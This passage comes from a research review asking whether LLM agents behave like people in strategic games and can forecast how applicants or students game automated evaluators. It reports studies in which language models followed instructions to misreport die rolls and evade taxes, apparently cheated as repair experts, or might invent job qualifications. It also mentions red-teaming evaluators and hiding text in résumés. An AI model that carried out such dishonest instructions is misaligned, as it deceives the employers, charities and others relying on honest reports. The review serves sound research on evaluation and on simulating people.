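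Repeated searching was clearly better than a single repair, but an attacker who could read the code still succeeded in most attempts. Separating the grader from the agents did more to prevent ordinary cheating than all the later repairs combined. The nearest equivalent for a résumé screener might be to compare what a person can see with what the software reads, which defeats hidden text regardless of its wording.

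### What each round gives away

Reusing a test creates a related problem, which *Strategic Evaluation* (Truong, Wang and colleagues, 2026) analyses as a game. An evaluator tests AI models on a limited set of tasks but wants them to do well on everything that matters to society. If it publishes a fixed set of tasks, developers have no reason to work on anything else. If it draws tasks at random from a private set, developers who can't predict them have a reason to improve more broadly.

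That advantage shrinks with every round, because each round reveals some tasks. Suppose the evaluator reveals k tasks per round, so that the developer has seen m = kt tasks after t rounds. Truong and colleagues prove that the loss to society from narrow training is at most

4B × m / (m + N)

where N is the number of possible tasks and B is the largest difference in performance between any two models on one task. The proof assumes that the developer knows about every task and starts with an accurate idea of how much each one matters.

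With 400 possible tasks and eight revealed per round, the fraction m / (m + N) is 80/480, or 17%, after ten rounds, and 50% after fifty. Revealing one task per round keeps it to 11% after fifty rounds, but a one-task score has about eight times the variance of an eight-task score. These percentages are upper limits on the loss, which may be smaller.

As a remedy, Truong and colleagues propose that the evaluator keep adding the kinds of task it has neglected, guided by audits and users' complaints. In their simulations, the loss rose at first and then fell with these corrections, but kept growing without them.

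Someone who repairs an evaluator after each red-team test is in a similar position to the developer in the paper, though the paper isn't about red teams. If the red team reuses its attacks, the repairs may work against those attacks and little else. The evaluator's owner could therefore hide some attackers from whoever writes the repairs, and add new attackers as tricks turn up in real use.

The analogy is imperfect because developers in the model improve at the tasks they train for, while gaming an evaluator may raise scores without any improvement. New tests also take time to introduce. Truong and colleagues note that HELM, a public collection of benchmarks for language models, added only about 20 benchmarks in five years.

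## Whether language models play strategic games as people do

LLM agents can help predict how many people will use a trick only if the agents choose roughly as people would. Researchers can check this directly with laboratory games from economics, because the games have exact payoffs, many people have already played them, and a model can be given the same instructions. The games are far simpler than applying for a job, but in many of them, as in gaming an evaluator, the best choice depends on what other people will do.

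### The 11–20 money request game

In *The 11–20 Money Request Game*, Arad and Rubinstein (2012) had 108 economics students at Tel Aviv University play a two-player game once. Each player asks for a whole number of shekels from 11 to 20 and receives that amount. A player who asks for exactly one shekel less than the other receives an extra 20 shekels.

Asking for 20 is the obvious choice, since it brings the largest certain payment. A player who expects the other to ask for 20 should ask for 19, which pays 39. A player who expects the other to work that out should ask for 18, and so on. Economists call this level-k reasoning. A level-0 player follows a simple rule, here asking for 20, and a level-k player chooses the best response to a level-(k − 1) player, so in this game a level-k player asks for 20 − k.

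Standard game theory predicts something else. In a Nash equilibrium, no player can gain by changing strategy alone. No single number has this property: if everybody asked for 17, for example, each player would do better with 16. Players must therefore choose at random, with probabilities that make every number in use equally profitable. Asking for 20 always pays 20, and asking for a smaller number x pays

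x + 20 × p(x + 1)

on average, where p(x + 1) is the chance that the other player asks for one more. Setting this equal to 20 gives p(x + 1) = (20 − x)/20, so players ask for 20 with a probability of 5%, 19 with 10%, 18 with 15%, 17 with 20% and 16 with 25%. The remaining 25% goes to 15.

| Request | Level of reasoning | Equilibrium | Students |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0 | 5% | 6% |
| 19 | 1 | 10% | 12% |
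| 18 | 2 | 15% | 30% |
| 17 | 3 | 20% | 32% |
| 16 | 4 | 25% | 6% |
| 15 | 5 | 25% | 1% |
| 11 to 14 | 6 to 9 | 0% | 13% |

Most students stopped after one to three steps. Those who asked for 17, 18 or 19 usually explained their choice by such steps, while those who asked for smaller amounts often said they had guessed. Choo and Kaplan (2014), in *Are Behaviours in the "11-20" Game Well Explained by the level-k Model?*, also found that level-k models with some random error explained play in this kind of game better than models based on equilibrium.

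In equilibrium, half of all requests are 15 or 16, but only 7% of the students' requests were. A researcher who compared only the averages would miss this difference, because the students' average request was about 17.1, close to the equilibrium average of 16.75.

### Eight models and a random number

Gao, Burtch and colleagues (2024), in *Take Caution in Using LLMs as Human Surrogates*, gave the same instructions to eight language models, 1,000 times each, between February and April 2024. All but GPT-3.5 tended to ask for 19 or 20, so they reasoned less deeply than the students. GPT-4 asked for 19 every time.

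To compare whole distributions, Gao and colleagues used the Jensen–Shannon divergence. For two distributions P and Q with average M, it is

½ Σ P ln(P/M) + ½ Σ Q ln(Q/M)

which is 0 when they are identical and about 0.69 when they have no choice in common.

| Player | Distance from the students' choices |
|---|---|
| GPT-4, given only the rules | 0.50 |
| GPT-4, told that it is a human player | 0.50 |
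| Llama 3 8B, given only the rules (the closest of the eight) | 0.39 |
| Centaur, a model trained on data from many psychology experiments | 0.20 |
| Llama 3 70B, shown three worked examples (the closest with examples) | 0.16 |
| GPT-4, able to consult Arad and Rubinstein's paper | 0.13 |
| GPT-4o, trained further on the students' answers | 0.01 |

The equilibrium scores about 0.17 by the same formula, and a program that picks a number from 11 to 20 at random scores about 0.14. All eight models, when given only the rules, were therefore worse substitutes for the students than the random program. Only set-ups with access to the original results, or further training on them, beat that program.

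The retrained GPT-4o's success gives no assurance that it would play a new game as people do. Its training data reproduced the 108 students' choices, and the test compared it with those same choices, so it learned one known distribution. Retraining a model this way for a new evaluator would require data that already shows how people respond to that evaluator.

Changes to the prompt had effects that would be hard to predict. When prompted in Chinese, GPT-4 almost always asked for 20 instead of 19. Models given worked examples mostly copied the numbers in them. Gao and colleagues also had 143 Americans play, then gave the models each person's age, income, religion and other details, but this made the models' answers no more varied. Claude 3 Sonnet's answers also changed over time, from nearly always 20 in April 2024 to nearly always 19 that October.

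The models also responded differently from people when the rules changed. In one variant, a player who asks for 20 also wins the bonus if the other asks for 11. People then asked for 19 more often, but GPT-4 and Claude 3 Opus did not change their answers, and GPT-3.5 moved towards 12. For testing a remedy, this failure matters more than a poor match under the original rule does, as with Erlei and Meub's simulated experts.

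These models are now old, and some of their errors were elementary. Two of the Claude models sometimes treated the bonus as going to the player who asked for one shekel more. Newer models are unlikely to misread the rules so badly, but their training data may include descriptions of the experiment. When Gao and colleagues asked the 2024 models to recite the instructions of a more famous game, the beauty contest, the models did so correctly 75% to 100% of the time. Almost none could recite those of the 11–20 game. Human-like play in a famous game may therefore come partly from memorization.

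### Average, spread and change with experience

A simulated population can match people's average choice, the spread of their choices, or the way their choices change with experience. Matching one doesn't guarantee matching the others, and matching the average is the least useful for predicting how gaming spreads.

The best request depends on how the other players' requests are spread. Against a population of GPT-4 agents that all ask for 19, the best request is 18, which earns 38. Against the students, 18 earns 18 + 20 × 0.12 = 20.4 on average, and the best request is 17, which earns 17 + 20 × 0.30 = 23. Somebody who used the simulated players to plan a strategy against the students would choose 18 instead of 17 and expect nearly twice the payment they would get on average.

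Differences between people can also decide whether a trick catches on at all, as a model by the sociologist Mark Granovetter illustrates. Suppose each of ten students will start pasting keywords into answers once enough classmates do it. The first student needs no classmates to go first, the second needs one, the third needs two, and so on up to nine. The first student starts, the second follows, and eventually all ten are doing it. These students need 4.5 classmates on average, but if all ten needed that many, nobody would start. If the second student needed two classmates instead of one, the average would rise only to 4.6, but the trick would stop with the first student.

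How long a trick for gaming the evaluator takes to spread depends on how quickly students learn from experience. They have to notice what their classmates do, see that it works and change their own habits. If simulated students never revise their behaviour, the trick won't spread beyond those who started using it. If they learn much faster than real students, the simulation may predict the right final level of cheating but underestimate how much time a school has to respond.

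### Games in which the average is right

The evidence that language models play strategic games as people do is strongest for average behaviour. *Divergent Minds, Convergent Baselines* (Teo, 2026) lists 15 comparisons of models and people. In the largest, Mei and colleagues (2024) compared GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 with records of 88,595 people playing games of trust, fairness and cooperation. On average, the models' behaviour was statistically indistinguishable from that of a random human, though it leaned towards generosity. *Propensity to trust in Large Language Models* cites a separate study in which advanced models playing a trust game adjusted to risk and to the prospect of getting something back, much as people do.

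A language model can resemble a random person more easily than it can resemble a population. In the 11–20 game, 12% of the students asked for 19, so a single request for 19 would not identify the player as a model, but a thousand in a row would.

Language models' average behavior also sometimes differs from people's. In a single round of the prisoner's dilemma, each of two players does better by betraying the other, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both betray. In one 2023 comparison that Teo lists, GPT-3.5 cooperated 65% of the time and people 37%.

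Two studies of longer interactions are more encouraging, because they look at how a group changes. Del Rio-Chanona, Pangallo and Hommes (2025) put LLM agents into laboratory markets where traders' price forecasts help to set the price. The agents reproduced broad trends from the human experiments, though they differed from one another less than people do. *Collective cooperation without individual fidelity in LLM agents* compares nine open-weight models with people who played a repeated prisoner's dilemma in a network. The model selected for closer study reproduced the early fall in cooperation and the later levelling off, but did not consistently match people at finer levels of behaviour.

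This is evidence that LLM agents can follow a human trend over time. But the researchers could compare nine models with human data, and trying more models makes it more likely that one fits by chance. The owner of a new evaluator has no such human data to use in choosing a model.

### Populations of near-identical players

*LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (Teo, 2026) tested six sizes of Qwen 2.5, a model family from 2024, in 360 combinations of size, randomness, numerical precision, training and wording. One of the games was the beauty contest, in which everyone picks a number from 0 to 100 and the closest to two-thirds of the average wins. A level-0 player might pick 50, a level-1 player 33 and a level-2 player 22. In the original human experiment, guesses averaged 36.7 and fell into several clusters.

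Each model instead gave mostly one or two numbers. The largest nearly always answered 44.44, which is 100 multiplied twice by two-thirds. Raising the temperature, the setting that controls randomness, generally scattered the answers around one number without producing separate groups of shallow and deep thinkers. Mixing agents with different settings increased the spread more, raising Teo's measure of it from 0.109 to 0.179, compared with 0.200 for people. But a mixture can match people on this measure and still contain the wrong kinds of player, because it captures only the amount of spread.

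More recent models show the same lack of variety. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026) compares seven models with people in a two-player race to develop AI, where players can take unsafe actions. GPT-5-nano clustered at the safe end and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite near the unsafe end. People's play ranged widely, and no single model behaved like the human population. The analysis labelled only 33.2% of the human records as human, because much of the rest resembled one model or another.

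In *Same Method, Different Task* (2026), 92% of Claude agents, 95% of Nova agents and 100% of Llama agents belonged to the same cooperative type. Human groups also contain free riders, who benefit from others' restraint but show none themselves. None of the 540 agents took the maximum amount of the resource in every round, even though 141 of them could stay solvent only by taking a lot and would have harmed nobody by doing so. Between 22% and 32% of those 141 agents went bankrupt. The researchers did not vary the agents' personas, so better instructions might have produced more variety.

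A simulated population of such agents would badly underestimate gaming, because free riders are the people most likely to try it. Other simulations could overestimate it. In Erlei and Meub's repair market, the experts played by GPT-5.1 cheated nearly every time when nobody gave them a goal. Nearly all the agents in each population behaved the same way, and a tester can't assume either that they will be honest or that they will cheat.

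### Learning too little or too fast

Teo's other game was a public goods game, with human data from 96 people in St. Gallen, Switzerland. Four players receive 20 tokens in each of ten rounds and decide how many to put into a common pot. Each token in the pot pays 0.4 to every player, so contributing one costs the giver a net 0.6 but earns the group 1.6.

People gave 0.91 tokens less with each round, while every size of Qwen gave between 0.13 and 0.24 tokens more, averaged over the other settings. By the tenth round, these trends amount to a fall of about eight tokens for people and a rise of one or two for the models. Teo also measured the Kolmogorov–Smirnov distance, which is the largest gap between the cumulative distributions of what people and agents gave. The average distance for each size was between 0.40 and 0.52. A distance of 0.40 could mean, for example, that 70% of people but only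 30% of agents gave a certain amount or less.

When Teo asked the largest model how much it would give if the others gave a certain amount, its answer rose by 0.47 to 0.70 tokens for each extra token from the others, close to the usual range of 0.5 to 0.7 for people who cooperate conditionally. Yet its actual contributions did not decline over the rounds as people's did. Asking simulated applicants how they would react to cheating rivals may therefore reveal little about what they would do after losing to them for several rounds.

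*Beyond Nash Equilibrium* (Zheng, Zhou and Wang, 2025) tested whether language models can learn to beat a predictable opponent. It had six models from 2024 and early 2025 play rock-paper-scissors against two simple programs, and compared their results with those of people in an earlier experiment. One program repeats its move after a win and, after a loss, switches to the move that just beat it. The other repeats its move after a loss and, after a win, switches to the move it just beat.

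| Player's wins minus the program's | People | Six models, average | DeepSeek-R1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Program that repeats after a win | +2.0 | +4.5 | +7.0 |
| Program that repeats after a loss | +6.4 | −6.4 | −20.3 |

People beat both programs. The models did better than people against one program but lost to the other, and DeepSeek-R1, a model trained to reason at length, lost most heavily. An average of the two results would have shown people ahead but hidden that the models' success depended on the opponent.

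Three later models learned faster than people. In *Discovering Differences in Strategic Behavior between Humans and LLMs* (Wang, Kasenberg and colleagues, 2026), 411 people and four models from 2025 played 300-round games against 15 programs. Gemini 2.5 Pro, Gemini 2.5 Flash and GPT 5.1 won more often than people against the programs with fixed strategies. These models came close to the best possible win rate sooner, but people eventually reached a similar level. The fourth model, GPT OSS 120B, got worse as the game went on.

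To find out why, Wang and colleagues used AlphaEvolve, a system in which a language model writes and improves programs, to search for short programs that predict each player's next move. The program that best described people counted how often the opponent had played each move. The one for Gemini 2.5 Pro also tracked which move the opponent tended to play after each of its previous moves. Programs fitted to people predicted the models' moves less well, and vice versa. The programs are hypotheses about how the players think, and the human one describes an average player, so it may not fit experts.

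The two kinds of error would distort a forecast in opposite directions. Agents like Teo's would keep cooperating after real people stopped, so the simulation would understate how far gaming spreads. Agents like GPT 5.1 might notice in the first week a grader's weakness that real students would take a term to notice. A school could then wrongly reject a grader it could have repaired in time.

### Whether stronger reasoning helps

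Whether language models play as people do depends partly on when researchers test them. In 2024, the models in the 11–20 game thought fewer steps ahead than people, so better reasoning might have brought them closer. But improving models can also overtake people. Wang and colleagues cite a 2024 study of a shorter version of rock-paper-scissors in which GPT-3.5 did no better than chance and GPT-4 still did worse than people. By 2025, the best models did better than people. Models that improve in this way will match people's average performance for a while as they overtake them, but that match is little evidence of how later models will play.

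Results from other games also suggest that strong models play more rationally than people. Teo cites a 2025 study in which frontier models guessed about 18 in the beauty contest, where people guess about 37 and perfectly rational players would guess 0. A 2024 study Teo also cites found that models with better reasoning played a bargaining game more as theory predicts than as people do. *Noise, Adaptation, and Strategy* (2025) reports that LLM agents drift towards rational, profit-maximising choices, and that adding human examples to the prompt does not restore the full variety of human decisions.

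Teo's theory paper offers an explanation. It describes a human decision as the choice that standard theory prescribes plus a correction, δ, which reflects people's limited ability to calculate:

human choice = theoretical choice + δ

A language model has been trained on the solutions to famous games, so it can retrieve the theoretical choice, and its δ should be close to zero. In an unfamiliar game, it would have to calculate, and would make its own kinds of errors. The paper reports no experiment, and some of the evidence it cites doesn't fit this account. In standard theory, a selfish player should never cooperate in a single prisoner's dilemma, yet GPT-3.5 cooperated more often than people did. Retrieval may explain some of the play in famous games, but the training that makes chatbots considerate probably matters too.

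#### The same model with reasoning on and off

Andric (2026), in *Diversity Without Fidelity*, switched reasoning on and off within the same models, which avoids mixing the effect of reasoning with the other differences between two models. Five agents negotiated a regulation, such as limits on banks' trading, for up to 15 turns. Each turn, one agent could support, oppose, concede, make a counter-offer or leave. An authority would decide whatever remained unsettled at the end. The models, from 2025 and early 2026, were Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite, DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.2.

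Only one of 180 negotiations ended in agreement with reasoning off, and none of 135 did with reasoning on. GPT-5.2 made a counter-offer on every turn of every negotiation. DeepSeek's agents varied their behavior far more. In a scenario about electricity cuts, they softened their positions in 93% of runs, and no two of the 15 runs followed the same path, but all 15 failed to reach agreement. A researcher who checked only for varied behavior would have found these agents satisfactory.

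The study has no human players, so Andric compares the results with agreement rates from other settings, such as real negotiations over US regulations, which reach full consensus about a third of the time. These rates can't show how often people would agree in the simulated talks. But 15 failures in 15 runs imply a true failure rate of at least 80%, with 95% confidence, and the 135 failures together imply at least 97%. No documented kind of negotiation among several parties always ends the same way.

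The agents lost nothing when the authority decided, so refusing to concede might have been sensible. In response, Andric had hand-written programs play the same game, and those that gradually conceded as time ran out agreed in 14 of 15 runs. This shows that agreement was possible, but not that holding out was a mistake. Language models also reached agreement in 141 of 180 runs when they kept a short notebook of concessions and open issues. With the notebook, however, Gemini and DeepSeek compromised nearly every time, which is also unlike people. This small change to the agents' memory greatly changed the outcome, while reasoning had almost no effect.

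Some evidence favours reasoning. Andric cites a 2026 study by Guiomar and colleagues, which found that reasoning brought models closer to human thinking in a single-agent task. In Teo's experiments, larger Qwen models were better at adjusting their stated contributions to what others gave. Both results concern single answers, and neither shows that better reasoning gives a population the right variety or makes it learn at a human pace.

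The newest models may be poor at imitating human reasoning mistakes. *Imperfectly Imperfect* (2026) tested LLM personas on questions with a tempting wrong answer that many people give. GPT-5.6 Sol did not make these mistakes, with reasoning on or off, even when its instructions described a person who seldom stops to reflect. Some other models followed such instructions more closely. A strong model may therefore fail to simulate applicants who misjudge a scoring rule, as many of Ebrahimi and colleagues' participants did.

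## Making simulated people realistic, including those who cheat

Language models given only the rules of a game tend to simulate nearly identical players. Researchers have tried to correct this by giving each agent a real person's history, or by training the model on records of people's behavior. A test of gaming also needs agents that are dishonest about as often as people are. This is a separate problem, because developers train language models to behave well.

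### Agents built from interviews

*AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024) simulated 1,052 individual Americans. An AI interviewer spoke to each person for about two hours about their life and their views on society. The participants then filled in surveys and played five economic games for money, and repeated these tasks two weeks later. To simulate someone, the researchers gave a language model (Claude Opus 5.5 in the latest version of the study) that person's interview, survey answers or both, and told it to respond as that person would. They withheld the answers the model had to predict.

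Accuracy on the General Social Survey, a long-running survey of American attitudes, is the share of 150 questions on which the agent chose the same answer as the person. For the games, the researchers put every choice on a scale from 0 to 1 and averaged the gap between agent and person. If a player gave away 30% of the money and the agent gave away 50%, the gap would be 0.2.

| | Survey answers predicted correctly | Average error in the games |
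|---|---|---|
| Random guessing | 35% | 0.39 |
| The sample's typical answer for everyone | 59.3% | 0.28 |
| Agent given demographics only | 60.4% | 0.27 |
| Agent given the interview | 69.4% | 0.28 |
| Agent given the interview and surveys | 72.8% | 0.29 |
| Smaller model trained on other participants' answers | 75.2% | 0.24 |
| The same people two weeks later | 79.5% | 0.21 |

The agents should be compared with guessing the typical answer, which requires no knowledge of the individual. Agents given only a demographic profile barely beat this baseline on the survey, while agents given the interview and surveys beat it by 13.5 points. People repeated only 79.5% of their own answers, and dividing the latter agents' 72.8% accuracy by that figure gives 92%, but the typical answer would score 75% on the same scale.

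The interviews didn't help in the games. The agents chose the option that earned the most money more often than people did, even when they had more information about each person. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may capture the values people express without showing how they act when they have something to gain. Gaming an evaluator is more like playing these games than answering the survey. An applicant who plans to cheat also has good reason to hide it from an interviewer.

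The smaller model achieved its lower error in the games by giving nearly everyone the same answer, so the result is less impressive than it looks. Training also reversed the model's bias, from keeping too much to contributing too much to the group. An employer might overestimate gaming with the original agents and find hardly any with the trained model.

Park and colleagues also ran five published psychology experiments on both the people and the agents. Agents given only demographics exaggerated the effects by a median factor of 8.2, and those given interviews and surveys by 4.9. Testing a remedy for cheating is the same kind of experiment. If the factor of 4.9 applied, a warning that reduced cheating by 20 percentage points among the agents would reduce it by only about 4 among people. The agents were better at distinguishing large effects from small ones than at matching their size. Simulated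 and real effects had a correlation of 0.92, though five experiments are too few to rely on.

### Predicting a shopper's next click

Website logs record what people do rather than what they say about themselves in interviews. *Can LLM Agents Simulate Multi-Turn Human Behavior?* (Lu, Huang and colleagues, 2025) used 31,865 Amazon shopping sessions to test whether language models could predict each customer's next action. The model received a simplified version of the page and a record of everything the customer had done so far. A prediction counted as correct only if it matched the type of action, the button or search box, and the exact search words. The researchers calculated accuracy for each session and then averaged the results, so that long sessions didn't dominate.

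The best model without extra training, DeepSeek-R1, was right 11.86% of the time. Qwen2.5-7B, a much smaller model, improved from 4.25% to 17.26% after training on other sessions, with explanations of the customers' actions that another model had written. These figures are low partly because the measure is strict and would give no credit to a model that searched for "blue mug" when the customer typed "mug blue". The models also couldn't see the product pictures.

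The researchers separately tested whether the model could tell if a session would end in a purchase. They used an F1 score, as in the test of the medical grader, here calculated from precision P (the share of predicted purchases that happened) and recall R (the share of real purchases predicted):

F1 = 2PR / (P + R)

DeepSeek-R1 had an F1 score of 20.01% and the trained Qwen model had 33.86%. About 13.9% of all sessions ended in a purchase, so a program that always predicted a purchase would have a precision of 13.9%, a recall of 100% and an F1 of 24.4%. If the test sessions had the same share of purchases, DeepSeek-R1 did worse than this program and the trained model did somewhat better.

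The untrained models bought too often and gave up too rarely. When a search for "disney gift" disappointed a real customer, they tried "disney gift card", whereas Claude clicked on a product. Lu and colleagues suspect this happens because developers emphasize completing tasks. In a test of an evaluator, agents with this habit might keep applying after real people would have lost interest, which would exaggerate how many applicants discover a trick. The trained model was closer to people in how it searched, browsed and left. But it learned from logs of the same website, and a new evaluator has no logs to learn from.

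Lu and colleagues conclude that LLM agents may already be useful for finding usability problems but not for comparing two versions of a page, where a small error in the agents' behaviour can reverse the result. Comparing two evaluators, or one evaluator with and without a remedy, is the same kind of task as comparing two versions of a page.

### Simulated customers and real ones

Developers of AI agents already depend on simulated people. In a widely used test called τ-bench, an AI agent handles customer service requests under a company's rules, and a language model plays the customer. Two studies from 2026 replaced the simulated customer with real people.

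*Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 31 simulated customers with 451 people on the same 165 tasks with the same agent. The simulated customers were more alike and more cooperative. They volunteered more information at the start, objected less often when something went wrong, and tended to rate the service more favourably. Someone who wants an undeserved refund would hold back awkward facts and argue after a refusal. So a company that tested its refund agent on these simulated customers could easily conclude that nobody could talk the agent into breaking the rules.

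*Lost in Simulation* (Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues, 2026) compared an AI agent's performance with simulated customers to its performance with human participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. The agent's success rate varied by up to 9 percentage points depending on which model played the customer. The simulated customers made the agent look worse on hard tasks and better on moderately difficult ones than the human participants did. These opposite errors can cancel out in an average, so a simulation could produce the right overall success rate but the wrong rate for both kinds of task. The simulated customers were the poorest substitutes for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English.

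Some faults in a simulated customer leave the final result unchanged. *UserProxyBench* (2026) describes a simulated customer that gave its phone number before the agent asked for it, so the agent never had to do part of its job. The benchmark scores whether the simulated customer follows its instructions, which is easier to check than whether it behaves like a person.

Some evidence is positive. *MirrorBench* (2026) reports that in an earlier project, SimulatorArena, simulated users with detailed profiles ranked AI assistants for maths tutoring and document writing in nearly the same order as people did. *LLM Agent Meets Agentic AI* (2025) paired real customers of Amazon's shopping assistant with agents built to resemble them, and found that the agents approximated the customers' behaviour but with important gaps. An employer choosing between two screeners may need only a correct ranking,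 but none of these users had a reason to deceive the assistant they were judging.

### Agents that cheat too much

In *Delegation to Artificial Intelligence can increase dishonest behaviour* (Köbis, Rahwan and colleagues, 2025), people and language models received the same dishonest instructions. The main task was to report ten die rolls for one cent per point reported. Honest reporting would earn about 35 cents on average, and reporting all sixes would earn 60.

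The researchers first had 390 people write instructions for whoever would report the rolls on their behalf. Another 975 people, who had a financial incentive to follow the instructions, then acted as the reporters, as did four language models (GPT-4, GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama 3.3). Nearly all the people and models followed instructions to report honestly. When told to cheat fully, Llama complied 79% of the time and each of the other models 98%, but many of the people reported honestly instead.

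In a second task, participants owed a 35% tax on money they had earned, and the tax went to the Red Cross. Across the two tasks, people followed about 25% to 40% of the instructions to cheat fully. The models followed about 95% in the die task and 60% in the tax task.

Suppose a coaching company tells 1,000 job seekers to invent a qualification. If they obeyed as often as the people in the experiment, 250 to 400 would invent one. Agents that obeyed as often as the models would give an estimate of 600 to 950, which is 1.5 to 3.8 times too high. This is only an illustration, because job seekers would be lying for their own benefit, while the reporters in the experiment were lying for someone else's.

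A single sentence in the prompt could change the models' behaviour. Köbis and colleagues added either a general reminder about fairness, a reminder that misreporting a die roll is dishonest, or an outright ban on misreporting. The ban worked best, especially when it came at the end of the user's instructions rather than in the developer's. GPT-4 usually stopped cheating with any of the messages, while the newer models were more likely to continue. Anyone who writes prompts for simulated applicants could therefore raise or lower the rate of cheating by accident. An instruction to maximise profit can also affect the rate without mentioning dishonesty, as it did for Erlei and Meub's experts.

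#### People who let a machine do it

People also cheat more when a machine acts for them. Köbis and colleagues varied how participants could delegate reporting their rolls.

| How people reported their die rolls | Share who stayed honest |
|---|---|
| Reported the rolls themselves | 95% |
| Wrote exact rules for a machine | about 75% |
| Chose example data to train a machine | about 50% |
| Set a dial between accuracy and profit | about 15% |

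People using the dial didn't have to spell out a lie. Similarly, a job seeker can tell an AI assistant to "get me as many interviews as possible", and the assistant may then invent things the job seeker would not have written. An employer should therefore simulate applicants who write their own applications separately from those who hand the work to an assistant. An obedient LLM agent might be a fairly realistic simulation of the second group.

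The table is also a useful test for simulated people. A population that was honest 95% of the time would match the first row, but to be convincing, its honesty would also have to fall to about the levels in the other three. The models' training data may include descriptions of the experiment, so a tester would need to disguise the task.

### Agents that cheat too little

*Too Good to be Bad* (2025), by contrast, tested language models on characters ranging from heroes to villains and found that they played the less moral characters less faithfully. The models had most trouble with deceit, manipulation and selfishness. The researchers attribute this to safety training, which rewards helpfulness and honesty. A model's general conversational skill did not reliably predict how well it played villains.

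This is consistent with the die-roll results, because reporting a six takes no imagination, whereas playing a convincing villain means inventing lies and keeping them up for a whole scene. A model may therefore carry out a trick that the tester has described but be poor at inventing one. In a simulation of job seekers, that would lower the count of cheats and also hide weaknesses nobody has thought of yet. But the villain study measured acting rather than decisions about money, so it can't show how large the error would be.

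A simulation could undercount cheating if some agents won't fully play the cheats they're assigned. If a tester tells 100 of 1,000 agents to play unscrupulous applicants, and 40 of them refuse or tone down the role, the simulation will show 6% cheating instead of 10%. The tester should record refusals separately from honest applications, because an agent's refusal to play a cheat isn't evidence that a real applicant would be honest.

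The two errors can also offset each other. Agents that always obey and agents that refuse might together produce the right total under one evaluator but the wrong total under another, as with a mixture of selfish and fair experts in the repair market.

### When a simulation merely looks right

Many simulations have never been compared with real behaviour. *Do Large Language Models Solve the Problems of Agent-Based Modeling?* (Larooij and Törnberg, 2025) reviews 35 studies in which LLM agents interact to represent human behaviour. In 15 of them, the only check was subjective, such as asking people whether the agents seemed believable. Another seven used objective checks only as secondary evidence. Some researchers asked a language model to judge whether the simulation was realistic.

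Larooij and Törnberg argue that a simulation should instead have operational validity, meaning that its results are accurate enough for its purpose across the situations where people will use it. But researchers who want to know how a change to a social network would affect its users often check whether the simulated posts read like real ones, when they should check whether the agents share and reply as users do. Similarly, a simulated cover letter can sound human even though no real applicant would tell the lies in it.

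In one of the reviewed studies, simulated agents reproduced the herd effect on Reddit, in which an early like or dislike influences later ones, but they followed the herd more than people do. Checking only whether the effect appeared would have missed this exaggeration. If simulated students copied one another as readily, a cheating trick would spread through the class faster than it would in real life.

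In the review's published version, *Validation is the central challenge for generative social simulation*, Larooij and Törnberg add that most of the studies relied on a single run, although the same set-up can give different results each time. Cost is one reason. They estimate that one run with 100 agents would cost $5 with a cheap model and $100 with GPT-4.1, at June 2025 prices. Testing ten values of each of two settings, with ten repetitions, takes 1,000 runs, which would cost $5,000 or $100,000. (They give half a million dollars for the second figure, but their own prices don't support it.)

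Researchers who favour simulation accept much of this. *LLM Social Simulations Are a Promising Research Method* (2025) defines the goal as accurate and verifiable data that researchers could use as if it came from human subjects, which is at least as strict a standard. The two sides mainly disagree about whether anyone can meet it where no human data exists. Larooij and Törnberg doubt that the field has done so yet, and suggest that LLM simulations may be most useful for exploring ideas at an early stage.

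#### Fitting agents in one game and testing them in others

Manning and Horton (2025) offer the strongest reply in *General Social Agents*. They point out that it is easy to write a prompt that matches known results but is useless elsewhere. Suppose people who have $20 to share usually give away between $6 and $9. An agent told to pick a number from 6 to 9 will match them, even on data the researcher set aside, but its answers will make no sense when the sum is $5. An agent told to be "self-interested but fair" might work in both cases. Only a test in a different game can distinguish the two prompts.

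They wrote prompts describing different depths of strategic reasoning and found the mixture that best matched the students in the 11–20 game. They then tested this mixture on other versions of the game. Agents based on historical figures or personality types sometimes matched one version but failed on others. They also registered their plans in advance and recruited people to play four new games. The fitted agents' prediction error was 53% to 73% lower than that of agents without special instructions.

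The largest test used a family of 883,320 new games, almost none of which any model could have seen in training. The researchers drew 1,500 at random and had 4,500 people play one each. They then measured how much probability each method had assigned to people's choices. In the average game, the fitted agents assigned 1.54 times as much as ordinary agents, 1.48 times as much as a standard model of limited reasoning and 1.38 times as much as the Nash equilibrium. At a ratio of 1.54, for example, the fitted agents would give a choice about a 31% chance if ordinary agents gave it 20%.

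Because the games were a random sample, the result holds for the whole family of games. It doesn't extend to résumés or essays. It also covers only people's first attempt at a game, not how they change their tactics after a rejection, which is important for understanding how people would go about gaming an evaluator.

### Predicting how people will game a new evaluator

The same method would work for an evaluator. Suppose an employer wants to replace its résumé screener. It would first adjust the simulated applicants until they behave like the real ones in its logs. If 1% of real applicants hid text in their résumés, for instance, 1% of the simulated ones should too. It would then check the simulated populations against logs from a different screener, perhaps one it used in the past, and discard any that matched only the first set of logs. Before the launch, it would run the remaining populations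 against the new screener and record a forecast. Afterward, it would compare the forecast with the new logs.

It is essential to compare the agents' forecast with a simple one, because a forecast that looks good may be no better than assuming no change. If 1% of applicants hid text before the screener changed, the agents predict that 3% will do so afterwards, and the true figure is 2%, a forecast of no change would have been equally close. Randomly assigning applicants to the old or new screener for a while would also help, because otherwise a rise caused by a popular video about hidden text could look like an effect of the new screener.

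Nobody appears to have published such a test with LLM agents and an evaluator that people try to game. The closest study is Björkegren and colleagues' preregistered phone experiment in Kenya, which used simple formulas to represent people. The researchers fitted the costs of manipulation under one set of payment rules and forecast behaviour under others. The forecast was close for the robust rule but far too high for the ordinary one, so a simulation can pass this kind of test for one evaluator and fail it for another.

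A flawed forecast can still be good enough for designing a rule. Björkegren and colleagues simulated a case, chosen to show how badly ordinary methods can fail, in which the most informative behaviour was also the easiest to manipulate. They compared rules by their average squared error after people had responded to them.

| Rule | Error after people respond |
|---|---|
| Ordinary rule | 3,961 |
| Ordinary rule, retrained once | 626 |
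| Ordinary rule, retrained twice | 8.4 |
| Robust rule, costs known exactly | 1.9 |
| Robust rule, costs badly misjudged | 10.8 |

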